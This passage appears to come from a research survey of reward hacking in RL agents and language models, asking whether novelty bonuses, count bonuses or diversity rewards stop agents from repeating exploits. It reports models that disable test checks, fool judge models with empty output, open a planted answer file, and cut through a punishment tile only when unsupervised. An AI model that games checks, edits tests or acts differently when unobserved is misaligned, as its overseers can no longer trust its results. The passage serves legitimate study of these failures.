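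The agent could earn the reward only once for each screen and any others that looked much like it. At first this worked, and the agent soon left the starting room. But once outside, it stayed in a part of the first town with animated water and flowers, and people walking about, because different combinations of these kept counting as new screens. Just five people who can each stand in ten places can produce up to 100,000 scenes.

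Whidden fixed this by raising the threshold, so that a screen had to differ more before it counted as new. The animations then stopped earning rewards, and the agent explored the rest of the map. Whidden changed only the threshold, and each new screen still earned one reward.

A coarser measure can also miss real differences. According to GamesRadar's *AI spends 7,000 hours beating Pokemon Red's first gym*, the agent later got deep into a cave called Mt. Moon, where the passages all look much the same, but never found the way out. The higher threshold may have contributed, though neither account tests this. Whidden published the training code as PWhiddy, in *PokemonRedExperiments*. Its second version replaces the screen index with a reward based on map coordinates, which waves and flowers can't change. That version gets through the cave to Cerulean City, but it also includes other changes.

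### What the agents exploited next

GamesRadar reports that even after the repair, the agent ran away from every battle, because it earned rewards only for reaching new screens. Whidden therefore added a reward for the total level of the Pokémon the agent was carrying. The agent then put several of them into storage at a Pokémon Center and lost a lot of reward at once. From then on it avoided Pokémon Centers, where players heal their Pokémon, and Whidden had to adjust the rewards again.

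The agent also bought Magikarp, a nearly useless Pokémon, more than 10,000 times because each one added five levels to its total. The game allows this purchase only once per playthrough, so the agent must have made it in thousands of separate training sessions, with the exploit available again in each one.

These exploits came from a reward that Whidden added to make up for the first one's shortcomings. So they show a designer moving from one loophole to another, not an agent doing so under fixed rewards.

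*Pokémon Red via Reinforcement Learning* (Pleines, Addis and colleagues, 2025), which Whidden co-wrote, measured such effects more carefully. The agent earned 2 points for each completed event, such as an important battle, and 0.005 for each map coordinate it had not yet visited in that episode. It also earned 2.5 points for healing one Pokémon from no health to full, proportionally less for partial healing, and a further reward for levels. The researchers trained each version five times. Brock is the first gym leader, and Squirtle and Bulbasaur are two of the Pokémon an agent can start with.

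| Starting Pokémon and rewards | Beat Brock | Reached Cerulean City | Heals per episode | Coordinates visited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squirtle, all rewards | 99% | 85% | 13 | 4,275 |
| Squirtle, no coordinate reward | 0% | 0% | 0 | 35 |
| Squirtle, coordinate reward times ten | 4% | 0% | 0 | 3,284 |
| Squirtle, no healing reward | 99% | 91% | 1 | 5,637 |
| Bulbasaur, all rewards | 95% | 0% | 399 | 2,283 |
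| Bulbasaur, no healing reward | 97% | 26% | 9 | 4,787 |

Without the novelty bonus for coordinates, the agent hardly left its starting point. With ten times the bonus, it avoided battles and even menus to save steps for walking. The new rewards favored this, since an event was now worth 40 new coordinates instead of 400. But the agent needed to beat Brock to get further, and each completed event would also have lengthened its episode by 2,048 steps. It ended up visiting fewer coordinates than the agent with the smaller bonus.

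The agents that started with Bulbasaur found an exploit in the task's healing reward. They fought wild Zubats, bat-like Pokémon that drain health from their opponents. Bulbasaur has a move that drains it back, so a fight could go on almost forever, and each recovery earned the reward. Before Bulbasaur fainted, the agent went to a Pokémon Center for another heal. Some agents with other starting Pokémon instead fought near their home town and had the player's mother heal them.

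All of these agents still had the novelty bonus, but it was too small to matter. Fully healing one Pokémon was worth as much as visiting 500 new coordinates. The Bulbasaur agent visited 2,283 coordinates in an average episode, which earned it about 11 points, less than five full heals would. Pleines and colleagues didn't try the tenfold bonus with Bulbasaur, so it's unclear whether a larger bonus would have ended the healing loop, but it would probably have made agents avoid battles again.

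Removing the healing reward ended the loop but had side effects. Agents that started with Squirtle almost stopped visiting Pokémon Centers, and the share that beat the second gym leader fell from 27 to 7 percent. They also covered more of the map, which suggests that the coordinate bonus had more influence on their behavior. Results varied a lot between runs, so the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance.

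### Dancing with skulls

In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent exploited its bonus in a different way. Burda and colleagues compared random network distillation with a curiosity reward based on prediction error, keeping the rest of the method the same. The agent with the curiosity reward ended up going back and forth between two rooms. The game sometimes repeated the agent's previous action at random, so near the edge of a room it was impossible to predict whether one more step would take the agent across, and the prediction error never faded. The agent averaged 400 points at the end of training, compared with 2,497 for an agent with no bonus.

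Agents with random network distillation averaged 8,152 points. But Burda and colleagues noticed that once these agents had collected all the task reward they could reliably get, they often kept jumping back and forth over a moving skull, walking between laser gates, and stepping on and off disappearing bridges. Agents did something similar in Pitfall!, another Atari game.

Burda and colleagues tentatively suggest that dangerous moments stay rarer in the agent's experience than safe ones because they are hard to reach. This can't be the whole explanation, because an agent that keeps jumping over a skull should gradually become familiar with it. But when no more task reward is within reach, even a small remaining bonus can determine what the agent does. The agent also loses little by dying, because Burda and colleagues let it count future bonuses beyond the end of a game, so death only delays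 them.

"Exploration by Random Network Distillation" trains its agent to value novelty rewards from later games as well as the current one, but task rewards only from the current game. If task rewards from later games also counted, the agent could learn to collect a reward near the start, lose on purpose, and collect the same reward again in the next game.

The paper reports no fix for the skull behaviour, and it isn't clear that one was needed. The agent began it after collecting the rewards it knew how to get, so it did less harm than the loop between two rooms. The behaviour may still have taken time away from finding harder rewards. For example, to finish the first level, the agent has to save two keys instead of using them on nearby doors, and it rarely did so.

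### A hallucinated Oracle in NetHack

In the dungeon game NetHack, the player has to bring back an amulet from the lowest level. Agents almost never succeed, so researchers usually train them on the game score. Dharna and colleagues recount that many high-scoring agents in the NetHack Challenge, a 2021 competition, stayed on the early levels and kept killing monsters. This is a repetitive exploit, like the boat's loop in CoastRunners, and fading the reward for each kill would at least make it less rewarding.

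A later NetHack agent had a reward that faded with repetition and found a very different exploit. Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Motif*, asked Llama 2, a language model from Meta, to compare pairs of messages that the game displays, such as "The door opens." They trained a smaller network on its preferences to give each message $m$ a value $r(m)$. The agent received

$$\frac{r(m)}{N(m)^3}$$

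for messages in the better-rated half and nothing for the rest, where $N(m)$ counts how often the message has appeared in the current episode. The second appearance pays an eighth as much as the first and the tenth a thousandth. Even endless repetition of one message is worth only about 1.2 first appearances.

In one task, the agent also got a task reward of 50 for finding the Oracle, a character who lives several levels down. It earned this reward in about 30 percent of episodes, while agents trained on the task reward alone never did. But Klissarov and colleagues found that it almost never left the first level. It survived there for thousands of steps until it met a yellow mold, a monster whose flesh causes hallucinations. It killed and ate the mold, then stayed close to another monster without attacking it. Monsters look like other creatures to a hallucinating player, and once the nearby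 monster looked like the Oracle, the program that checks for success marked the task complete.

The agent therefore developed a new exploit despite count-based fading. It exploited the task reward, which didn't fade, and used skills it had learned from the bonus to survive long enough to do so. Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition" because the two rewards produced reasonable behaviour separately but an exploit when combined.

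Fading the task reward within an episode wouldn't have helped either, because the agent collected it only once per episode. Fading it across episodes would have reduced the reward both for hallucinating and for actually finding the Oracle, unless the similarity measure distinguished the two.

Two comparisons suggest that the language model's preferences among messages, rather than the fading, led the agent to the exploit. When the bonus faded in the same way but gave every message the same value, the agent made no meaningful progress on the task, real or hallucinated. When Klissarov and colleagues slightly reworded their instructions to Llama 2, the resulting agent went down through the dungeon to find the Oracle as intended.

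They also fixed the task by counting success only if the agent wasn't hallucinating. The agent still succeeded then, but less often.

### Archives that reward variety

Some systems search for a varied collection of solutions instead of training one agent on a novelty bonus. Dharna and colleagues describe a few cases where such a search exploited the definition of variety or filled the collection with exploits.

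ACES is a system that generates programming puzzles, with the aim of covering every combination of ten skills. One language model writes a puzzle, and another reads it and labels the skills it requires. In a test that started with only three puzzles, the first model began adding comments listing skills the code didn't need. The second model copied those skills into its labels, so the collection appeared varied while most of it was irrelevant code. The researchers fixed this by showing the second model only the code.

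In a robotics experiment, researchers rewarded walking styles that differed in how long each foot touched the ground. They had removed the usual rule that ends an episode when the robot falls, and the robot learned to drop down immediately and push itself along with its hips. The researchers had assumed that it couldn't move without touching the ground with its feet.

Rainbow Teaming searches for varied prompts that get unsafe answers from a language model. Its first version used a classifier to score how unsafe each answer was. The search filled its archive with prompts that led the classifier to score safe answers as unsafe. It had exploited the measure of quality, and the requirement for variety only ensured that the useless prompts were varied. The researchers replaced the classifier's score with a judge that compares answers, which was harder to exploit.

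### Loops that ended

Klissarov and colleagues also report a case where fading did stop a loop. They trained agents on the NetHack score and varied how quickly the bonus shrank with repetition. The agents performed well over a wide range of settings, but without any fading they got stuck in endless loops. Llama 2 had rated attempts to use armour and weapons highly, since using stronger equipment is normally a good strategy. These agents had no action for using such objects, so they kept attempting something they couldn't do.

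This is good evidence that fading can end a loop, because only the fading changed. But that loop exploited the novelty bonus. The same design did not stop the agent from exploiting the task reward in the other task, as one would expect from a rule that fades only the bonus.

Burda and colleagues trained some agents to play Montezuma's Revenge with only a novelty reward. The agents' scores rose at first, because collecting keys and opening doors leads to new rooms, but didn't stay consistently high. They had no reason to keep interacting with objects that had become familiar. When the score itself isn't rewarded, a novelty reward can therefore stop an agent from repeating a scoring behaviour, which in this case was a useful one.

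An exploit can also end without any novelty reward. In Minecraft, OpenAI's agents learned to make an item appear in their inventory without crafting it. The reward counted the item, but the agents couldn't use it to make anything else. Agents that started from a model trained on the opening minutes of human games avoided this exploit. Dharna and colleagues suggest that once an agent can make the more valuable items, it learns to ignore the shortcut because it leads to less reward overall. Exploration should help in this situation.

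None of these accounts describes a novelty bonus that broke a loop in a task reward the agent was still receiving.

### What gets reported

One well-documented case proves that an agent can exploit a novelty bonus, and the repair often reveals how the exploit worked. If raising a threshold stops an agent from watching the water, the similarity measure was very likely the problem. But case reports are weak evidence of how often exploits happen. Dharna and colleagues collected 26 anecdotes, 16 of them newly recounted by the scientists involved, and chose them because the behaviour was surprising. Nobody counted the projects in which nothing surprising happened, so we can't tell from the collection whether one bonus in ten goes wrong or one in a thousand.

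Successes are also harder to notice. If a novelty bonus keeps an agent from settling into a loop, the researcher sees only a score that rises as hoped and has nothing unusual to report. But some exploits go unreported because they look like success. The hallucinating agent seemed to have solved a task that no earlier agent had solved without human demonstrations, until someone watched it play. So it's unclear whether published cases make exploits seem more or less common than they are.

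Details can also change in retelling. Klissarov and colleagues report a success rate of about 30 percent for the hallucinating agent, while Dharna and colleagues report 40 percent.

These reports follow one exploit at a time, which is their main limitation as evidence about relocation. Whidden reports that the agent began to explore after the repair, but not how much of its time then went to other exploits. Pleines and colleagues provide more detail, counting heals, coordinates and completed events for every version of their rewards, but they note that reviewing thousands of episodes by hand was beyond the scope of their paper. A researcher who repairs a reward could get much of the missing information by classifying a random sample of episodes from before and after the change, including episodes in which nothing looks wrong.

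## Training experiments: does more exploration free a language model from an exploit?

Çağatan and Zhao's text gridworlds have a hidden score for every episode, which the case reports lacked. The researchers tested finished models on them and also trained four Qwen2.5 models (open models from Alibaba) with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, trying several ways to make them explore more.

At each step, the model sees the grid as characters, along with its last two observations and moves. It writes its reasoning and then moves up, down, left or right. An episode lasts at most 50 steps. The prompt doesn't explain the goal or the rewards. Before training, all four models scored near the bottom on both task reward and hidden score, so the exploits that appeared later came from training.

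### Why the first strategy that scores takes over

The training method was group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common way to train language models by reinforcement learning. The model plays several episodes from the same starting point, four in this case. The program adds up the task reward $r_i$ of each episode and compares it with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}$$

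Training makes everything the model wrote in that episode more likely if this "advantage" is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Suppose a model plays four episodes of Boat Race. In three it wanders and earns −30, −34 and −38, and in the fourth it finds the loop and earns 22. The looping episode gets an advantage of about 1.5, and the others get −0.4, −0.5 and −0.6, so later groups will contain more loops. Once all four episodes in a group loop and earn the same reward, every advantage is zero, and the task reward no longer changes the model.

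Çağatan and Zhao blame the lock-in on the models' initial competence. A model that can already read the map heads for the nearest reward, they argue, and so never tries the alternatives. (The untrained models weren't very competent, scoring between −24 and −36 in Boat Race, but they may have known enough to find the loop quickly.)

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) describes this kind of training with the Price equation from evolutionary biology, in which a trait spreads to the extent that it correlates with reproductive success. The paper substitutes reward for reproductive success, and its estimates closely tracked how traits changed in models trained with GRPO. A trait can therefore spread even if nobody meant to reward it, but if two behaviours earn exactly the same reward, this process favours neither.

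### Boat Race is a tie

In Boat Race, models of all four sizes ended up stepping on and off a single arrow tile. The 7B and 14B models earned a task reward of about 22 with a hidden score near 0. Driving laps for all 50 steps would give a hidden score of 50.

The code that Leike and colleagues published shows why the loop earns exactly as much as laps. The boat loses 1 point on every step, so entering a 3-point arrow tile yields a net 2. The track's eight tiles alternate between arrows and plain corners, so a boat driving laps enters an arrow tile on every second step, as does a boat in the loop. Both collect +2, −1, +2, −1 and so on, for a total of 25 after 50 steps. Because the rewards match step by step, the totals stay equal under discounting.

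Çağatan and Zhao list the maximum task reward as about 50, which would make laps worth twice as much as the loop. That figure is right for the 100-step episodes of the original grids, but they shortened theirs to 50 steps, which lowers the maximum to about 25. Their results fit the lower maximum, since Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned only 24.07 points from almost perfect laps, with a hidden score of 48.42. The trained models' 22 was therefore close to the best possible.

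Çağatan and Zhao describe the lap-driving policy as globally optimal and call the loop an exploration failure because the models never sampled that policy. But driving laps is optimal only for the hidden score, so the training reward would not favor laps even if a model discovered them.

Older agents that explored a great deal also learned the exploit. Leike and colleagues trained two standard algorithms, Rainbow and A2C, on the original grids for a million steps. Rainbow began with completely random moves and gradually reduced the randomness over 900,000 steps, so on a track with eight tiles it must have tried every move many times. Both algorithms still learned to move back and forth instead of finishing the race. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) used well-behaved boats for a different purpose and trained them on the hidden score,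 because a boat trained on the task reward finds the exploit by itself.

Information about the goal did help. When Çağatan and Zhao told Qwen3-235B-Instruct, without training it, to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9.06 to 21.96 and its task reward from −19.94 to 6.82. The model could follow the instruction without giving up any reward, so this is an easier case than one in which the exploit earns more than the intended behaviour.

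### In Absent Supervisor, the exploit pays more

In Absent Supervisor, the agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and again loses 1 point per step. The short way takes 3 steps and crosses a punishment tile, while the long way takes 9 steps and avoids it. A supervisor is present in half of the episodes, and markings beside the grid show the agent whether the supervisor is there. Crossing the tile lowers the task reward by 30 points only if the supervisor is present, but it always lowers the hidden score by 30 points. The designers want the agent to take the long way every time.

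The table gives the scores that follow from these rules.

| Behaviour | Task reward, supervised | Task reward, unsupervised | Average task reward | Average hidden score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the short way | 17 | 47 | 32 | 17 |
| Short way only when unsupervised | 41 | 47 | 44 | 29 |
| Always the long way | 41 | 41 | 41 | 41 |

An agent that explored perfectly and maximised its task reward would take the short way only when unsupervised. More exploration can't remove that behaviour, but it can help an agent that always takes the short way discover that the long way earns more reward under supervision. Its hidden score would then rise from 17 to 29, halfway to the intended 41.

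The trained models seem to fit this pattern. The 1.5B and 3B models ended with hidden scores near zero, far below their task rewards. At 7B, two of three runs reached a task reward of about 25 and a hidden score of about 10, and the third stalled. At 14B, the task reward was about 40 and the hidden score about 25, although training had not fully converged.

The 14B model must have taken the long, safe path in at least a third of its episodes, because its hidden score was 25 and a model that always took the short way could not score above 17. Çağatan and Zhao's statement that the models never discover the safe path therefore can't be quite right at 14B. Most likely the 14B model had learned to avoid the punishment by taking the long way when the supervisor was present. The difference between task reward and hidden score was about 15 at both 7B and 14B, which is what one would expect if both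 models still crossed the tile in every unsupervised episode.

### The attempted cures

Çağatan and Zhao first tried a prompt that encouraged exploration. In it, they told the model that it valued gathering information, and asked which areas it had not yet visited and whether the obvious move was the best. In Absent Supervisor, the model explored more at first, but once it found the short way, it converged to the same policy as before, only later.

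They also gave the model its last ten observations and moves instead of two, so it could notice when it was repeating itself, but this didn't help either. They report both tests only for Absent Supervisor, where exploration alone could never have produced the intended behaviour.

Another possible cause was the way GRPO assigns credit. It gives every move in an episode the same advantage, so a good move in a bad episode becomes less likely. GiGPO, a refinement of GRPO, also compares moves made from the same position in different episodes. Switching to GiGPO didn't change the results in Absent Supervisor or in a third grid, Island Navigation. This is to be expected if no episode contained the better route, because GiGPO can't favour a move that the model never made.

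The last attempted fix was an entropy bonus, applied here to the models' choice of tokens (the word fragments they write in). The models settled on the same exploits when the bonus had a weight of 0.01. When the weight was raised to 0.1, they wrote incoherent text and their rewards fluctuated widely at large negative values.

In Boat Race, even a small bonus for varied *moves* should have had some effect, because going forward and going back from an arrow tile lead to exactly the same rewards. An agent with a slight bias toward variety should therefore do each about half the time, for a hidden score of about 25. But the bonus applied to tokens, and the models wrote a passage of reasoning before each move, so they could collect most of the bonus by varying their wording while still making the same move. Çağatan and Zhao likewise conclude that the grids require sustained commitment to a different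 route, which random variation between tokens doesn't provide.

Island Navigation is the best test of whether these methods produced any real exploration, because the intended behaviour earns by far the most reward there. The agent has to reach a goal on an island without stepping into the water, and can earn up to 46 points. The smaller models learned to walk straight into the water. Drowning ends the episode and stops the penalty for each step, so it scored better than a long search that never found the goal. One 14B run found the goal reliably, but others of the same size didn't. An agent that explored enough should have learned to reach the goal, but neither the entropy bonus nor GiGPO stopped the models from drowning. These methods probably produced too little exploration to show what a stronger method would do.

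### What counting or fading would change

Çağatan and Zhao did not try a count bonus or reward decay, and no later study of these text grids seems to have tried them either. The rules of Boat Race are simple enough that part of the answer for that game can be worked out by hand.

Suppose the boat earns a bonus of $1/\sqrt{N}$ each time it enters a tile, where $N$ counts its visits to that tile within the episode. Over 50 steps, the boat collects about 17.3 points of bonus by looping on a single arrow tile and about 29.9 by driving laps, so the bonus breaks the tie in favour of laps.

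But the boat can also use another strategy, a creeping loop. It steps on and off the first arrow tile until it has entered that tile six times, then does the same at the next arrow. After 50 steps, it has gone round the track once. It has visited every tile six or seven times and collected exactly the same task reward and bonus as a boat driving laps, but its hidden score is 8 instead of 50.

Reward decay gives the same result. If each arrow tile loses a tenth of its current reward whenever the boat uses it, looping on one tile scores −22 over the episode, including step penalties. Laps and the creeping loop both score 7.8.

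| Behaviour over 50 steps | Task reward plus count bonus | Task reward with decay | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop on one arrow tile | 42.3 | −22.2 | 0 |
| Creeping loop | 54.9 | 7.8 | 8 |
| Laps | 54.9 | 7.8 | 50 |

Either remedy would get the boat off its first arrow tile, but neither would favour driving laps over looping on the next tile. That creeping loop is also much closer to what the trained models already did, so they would probably find it first. Discounting would favour laps, because they take the boat to fresh tiles sooner.

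The choice of similarity measure can also make the bonus favor the creeping loop over laps. If the bonus counted combinations of tile and move, as in Strehl and Littman's formula, the loop would earn 32.3 points of bonus and laps would earn 29.9, because the loop includes backward moves that laps don't need.

### Which exploit comes first

When several exploits are available, GRPO reinforces whatever scores early, which makes the first exploit fairly predictable. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a 1.5B Qwen model on mathematics problems. A second language model judged whether each answer was correct, and its verdict was the only reward. Such judges sometimes accept nonsense, like a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:" with nothing after them.

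The untrained model almost never wrote these patterns, so the researchers fine-tuned it on its own correct solutions after replacing some of them with 14 kinds of nonsense, in varying amounts. They defined the exposure of each kind as how often the model produced it multiplied by how often the judge accepted it. If the model produces a pattern in 2 percent of its answers and the judge accepts it 70 percent of the time, the model collects about 3.6 rewards from it in a training step with 256 answers.

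In all 12 main runs where the model exploited the judge, the first exploit was the one with the highest exposure. In only 6 of those runs, it was also the one the judge accepted most often. In four further runs, the researchers used a rule to reject one pattern outright, and the model exploited another pattern instead. Exposure had correctly predicted which pattern in three of those four runs.

The model exploited the judge only on problems that it could rarely solve. On a hard problem, an exploit is often the only answer in its group that earns a reward. In a group of eight, being the only rewarded answer gives that answer an advantage of about 2.5, compared with about 0.35 for each rewarded answer when seven earn the reward.

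The first exploit didn't always last. In one setting, the model produced "{" more often than "Thought process:", but the judge accepted "Thought process:" more often (86 percent of the time, versus 69 percent for "{"). In both runs, "{" came first and "Thought process:" had replaced it by the end of training. Once most answers in a group use the same exploit, the average reward is close to that exploit's acceptance rate. Another exploit can then spread if the judge accepts it more often and the model still produces it occasionally. In a run with a different pair of exploits, the more reliable one had already disappeared from the model's answers, and the first one stayed.

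This is relocation without any novelty bonus. It also suggests that more exploration in such a setting would help the model move from its first exploit to a more reliable one, because the model would keep producing rare patterns.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proposes a novelty penalty, the opposite of a novelty bonus, for systems that generate many answers and keep the one that a learned reward model scores highest. Generating more answers raises the chance that one wins because of an error in the reward model. The method subtracts a small penalty from the scores of typical answers and a large one from the scores of unusual answers, on the theory that reward models make their worst errors on unfamiliar material. This should make rare exploits harder to establish, but it offers little protection against an exploit that the language model already uses often.

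### A few examples are enough

Too little exploration can also protect a model. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) asks models to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. The model writes its answer in one file and can also edit a second file, which contains the test. The task reward depends on whether the test passes, while a hidden score checks the answer against the original puzzle.

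When the researchers trained eight models on the puzzles with reinforcement learning alone, only two learned to cheat. The other six got better at the puzzles. The researchers then fine-tuned models on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini before starting reinforcement learning. They had kept every solution that passed the test, including the fewer than 200 (about 1.2 percent) that passed by cheating. Several models that had not cheated before began to cheat within 100 training steps. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ended up cheating on 96 percent of puzzles, while Llama 3.1 8B still hardly cheated.

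The honest models could always edit the test, but they apparently didn't do so often enough for training to reinforce it until a few examples changed that. An exploration method that occasionally got them to edit the test could have had the same effect.

The models also settled on very narrow forms of cheating. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always disabled the check in the test file. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned to cheat without any examples, changed the target number to one it could reach. When Khalifa and colleagues had the 7B model choose tokens at random according to their probabilities, instead of always choosing the most likely one, its cheating fell from 96 to 85 percent. But more than 99.9 percent of the answers that cheated still disabled the check.

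Changing the rewards worked best during reinforcement learning. Normally, cheating and solving the puzzle both earn 1 point, and cheating is easier. Khalifa and colleagues reduced the reward for cheating to 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25. In each case, cheating fell below 20 percent and the models kept improving at the real puzzles. Solving a puzzle now earned more than cheating on it, which is also the condition under which a vanishing novelty bonus can help. Cheating still earned more than failing, so the rewards still favored cheating on puzzles the models couldn't solve.

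Prompts that forbade editing the test also brought cheating below 20 percent, but the model solved fewer puzzles. It solved none with the stricter prompt and about 40 percent with the milder one. Removing the cheating examples before fine-tuning gave the best result, with almost no cheating and about 78 percent of puzzles solved.

The penalty depends on detecting the cheating. That is easy in this environment, where a program only has to check whether the model changed anything it shouldn't have. Detecting an exploit that nobody has thought of would be much harder.

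Khalifa and colleagues also found cheating on tasks that were not part of the training. They tested the 7B model on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and looked at the solutions that passed the visible tests. The model had cheated in 3 percent of these before training and 38 percent afterwards, or 15 percent when trained with the largest penalty. Instead of disabling the test, as it had in training, the model wrote programs that returned the answers the visible tests expected.

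### Repeating a hack within a session

Something like lock-in can happen even when the model isn't being trained. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) gave language models text games and access to some files, and planted exploits among the files. For example, in the word-guessing game Wordle, one file contained the answer, and the environment automatically recorded whether the model opened it.

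In one experiment, each model played ten games of Wordle in a row and could remember the earlier ones. Three of the five models opened the file in at least some sessions: OpenAI's GPT-5-Codex, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. They often played several games before first opening it, but after that they almost always opened it again. Roth and colleagues call hacking "addictive".

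There are simpler explanations than the growing urge the word suggests. Each of the three models played 20 sessions, and some sessions may have been more prone to hacking from the start. These would contribute most of the first hacks and most of the later ones. A model that has found the file also no longer has to search for it, so the next hack takes only a command or two. Exploration came before the exploit here, and a model that had looked through the files sooner would probably have started hacking sooner.

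Roth and colleagues also found that making the games harder generally led models to hack more often, which resembles the result on hard mathematics problems. Explicitly forbidding hacks reduced the rate for every model but didn't eliminate hacking.

An experimenter could test how much of the repetition comes from remembering the file's location by moving the file after each game. If a model searched for the file again every time, it would be choosing the exploit even when that took as much effort as the first time. If it went back to guessing words, it had repeated the exploit mostly because the file was easy to find again.

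## Training experiments: rewarding varied answers and refusing credit for repeats

Çağatan and Zhao's entropy bonus rewarded variety in individual tokens. Other researchers reward variety in whole answers or images, or give credit for each piece of progress only once. Most wanted to keep models from repeating the same few answers, and only some were concerned with reward hacking. But when an exploit comes to dominate a model's answers, that is also a form of repetition.

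### Why training narrows a model's answers

Developers usually train a generative model to earn reward while penalising it for moving away from the original model. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, show what the best policy for this combination looks like. It multiplies the original probability of each output $y$ by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward:

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

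Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose two images start out equally likely and earn rewards of 0.9 and 0.8. With $\beta = 0.1$, the first becomes 2.7 times as likely as the second. With $\beta = 0.01$, it becomes about 22,000 times as likely. Without the penalty, the model would produce only the highest-scoring image. So a model can narrow its output even when the reward is accurate. If the reward is flawed, an exploit that scores only slightly higher can displace everything else.

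The penalty also becomes less effective during training, because it acts only on outputs that the model still produces. Once a kind of image disappears from the samples, nothing pushes the model to produce it again.

In *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, Song, Kempe and Munos (2025) measured the narrowing on mathematics questions. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B with GRPO and compared them with untrained copies that made the same number of attempts at the same questions. The models in training solved new questions faster at first but had solved fewer in total by the end. They also gave fewer distinct answers, even to questions they had never solved. The rewards give GRPO no training signal when every answer in a group is wrong, so the narrowing must have spread from questions the models could already solve.

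### Counting final answers

A model can word its reasoning in countless ways, but it reaches relatively few different final answers. In a large sample from the untrained models, Song and colleagues found fewer than 50 per question on average. That makes it practical to count them:

$$b(x,a) = \min\left\{1,\ \frac{1}{\sqrt{N(x,a)}}\right\}$$

$N(x,a)$ is the number of times the model has given answer $a$ to question $x$ during training. Training adds a multiple of the bonus $b$ to the usual GRPO advantage. Mathematically equivalent answers share a count, so a model can't earn the bonus again by writing 0.5 instead of 1/2.

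A model could easily exploit this bonus by writing its usual reasoning and then giving an arbitrary number. To guard against this "bonus hacking", Song and colleagues leave the final answer out of the training update, so training reinforces only the reasoning that led to a rare answer.

The bonus helped both models solve more of the training questions. On new questions, it clearly improved results only for Llama trained on the easier of two datasets. Song and colleagues suspect that the bonus sent the models back to wrong answers too often. A wrong answer is wrong every time, so one try is enough to rule it out, whereas count bonuses were designed for environments where an agent needs many tries to estimate a reward.

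A modified bonus, which subtracts a constant, worked better on new questions. With a constant of 0.5, an answer earns a positive bonus the first three times it appears, none the fourth time and a negative one after that. Since every answer loses the same amount, the subtraction shouldn't change which answers the training favours on average, so the improvement presumably comes from how the models learn. Song and colleagues switch the bonus off when every answer in a group is correct, because the subtraction would otherwise penalise the model for repeating a correct answer.

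They also tried counting repeats only within the current group of $n$ answers. Each answer loses

$$\frac{1}{n}\,\times\,(\text{number of other answers in the group that match it}).$$

This penalty ignores answers from earlier rounds of training, so a model could avoid it by giving the same eight distinct wrong answers to a question in every round, without exploring. The count over all of training has the opposite weakness, since a model could fill a whole group with one answer that had been rare so far. In practice, neither happened to an extreme degree. On unsolved questions, a group of eight contained 4.8 different answers on average with plain GRPO, 4.9 with the modified count bonus and 5.4 with the penalty within groups. Giving a bonus of 1 for each unique answer in the group, instead of penalising matches, brought no meaningful improvement.

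In these experiments, the task reward came from comparing each answer with the known solution. The models had no obvious way to exploit this reward, so the results show how the bonuses affect exploration but not whether they suppress hacking.

### Rewarding distance between responses

Final answers are easy to compare in mathematics, but a story or a summary has no final answer to count. Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, compare whole responses instead. A separate model turns each response $y_i$ into an embedding $\phi(y_i)$, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. For a group of $k$ responses to the same prompt, the matrix $L$ holds the similarity of every pair, $L_{ij} = \phi(y_i)\cdot\phi(y_j)$. Each response then earns

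$$r(x,y_i) + \alpha \log\frac{\det\!\big(L + I\big)}{\det\!\big(L_{-i} + I\big)},$$

where $r$ is the task reward, $\alpha$ sets the weight of diversity, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $L_{-i}$ is the similarity matrix without response $i$. The determinant is larger when the embeddings point in many different directions, so the fraction measures how much response $i$ adds to the variety of the group.

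With four responses and $\alpha = 1$, a response that matches the other three earns a bonus of 0.22. It earns 0.69 if the other three match each other but have nothing in common with it. A model can therefore gain at most 0.47 per response by making it different from the others.

The determinant matters because a simpler measure, the average distance between pairs of responses, can be high even when the responses form only two distant groups. Chen and colleagues asked each model 100 times to recommend a city to visit. A model trained only on quality recommended Tokyo 97 times and New York three times. With average distance as the diversity reward, the model recommended New Orleans 48 times, Asheville 37 times, and two other cities the remaining times. With the determinant, it recommended 11 cities, although Budapest still came up 45 times. If the cities had been exploits, either diversity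 reward would have made the model use its original exploit less and others more.

On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the determinant raised the share of problems with at least one correct answer in ten attempts from 87.9 to 91.2 percent. Single-attempt accuracy hardly changed, going from 76.8 to 76.3 percent.

Two other ways to encourage variety had worse side effects in the same comparison. On general instructions, an entropy bonus produced the most varied vocabulary but lowered the quality score from 5.65 to 4.71. On GSM8K, a method that favours unlikely responses more than doubled the variety of four-word phrases, but the share of problems solved within ten attempts fell to 80.4 percent. More varied wording therefore doesn't guarantee more variety in the useful part of an answer.

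### The right answer, followed by padding

Chen and colleagues obtained their GSM8K results with a reward model, a trained network that scores response quality. They had first tried the more common outcome reward, which checks only the final answer. With that reward, the model being trained learned to solve the problem correctly and then add random or irrelevant text.

In one example, the model is asked how many coins Gretchen has. It correctly answers 110, then starts on an unrelated multiple-choice question about the last digit of a sum of powers of 5. This is a bonus exploit. The checker ignored everything after the answer, so the extra text was not penalized. But the embedding covered the whole response, so the extra text made the response look different from the others in its group.

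The model had little incentive to vary the solution itself, because a different method might fail and lose the task reward. Padding after a correct answer earned the diversity reward without that risk.

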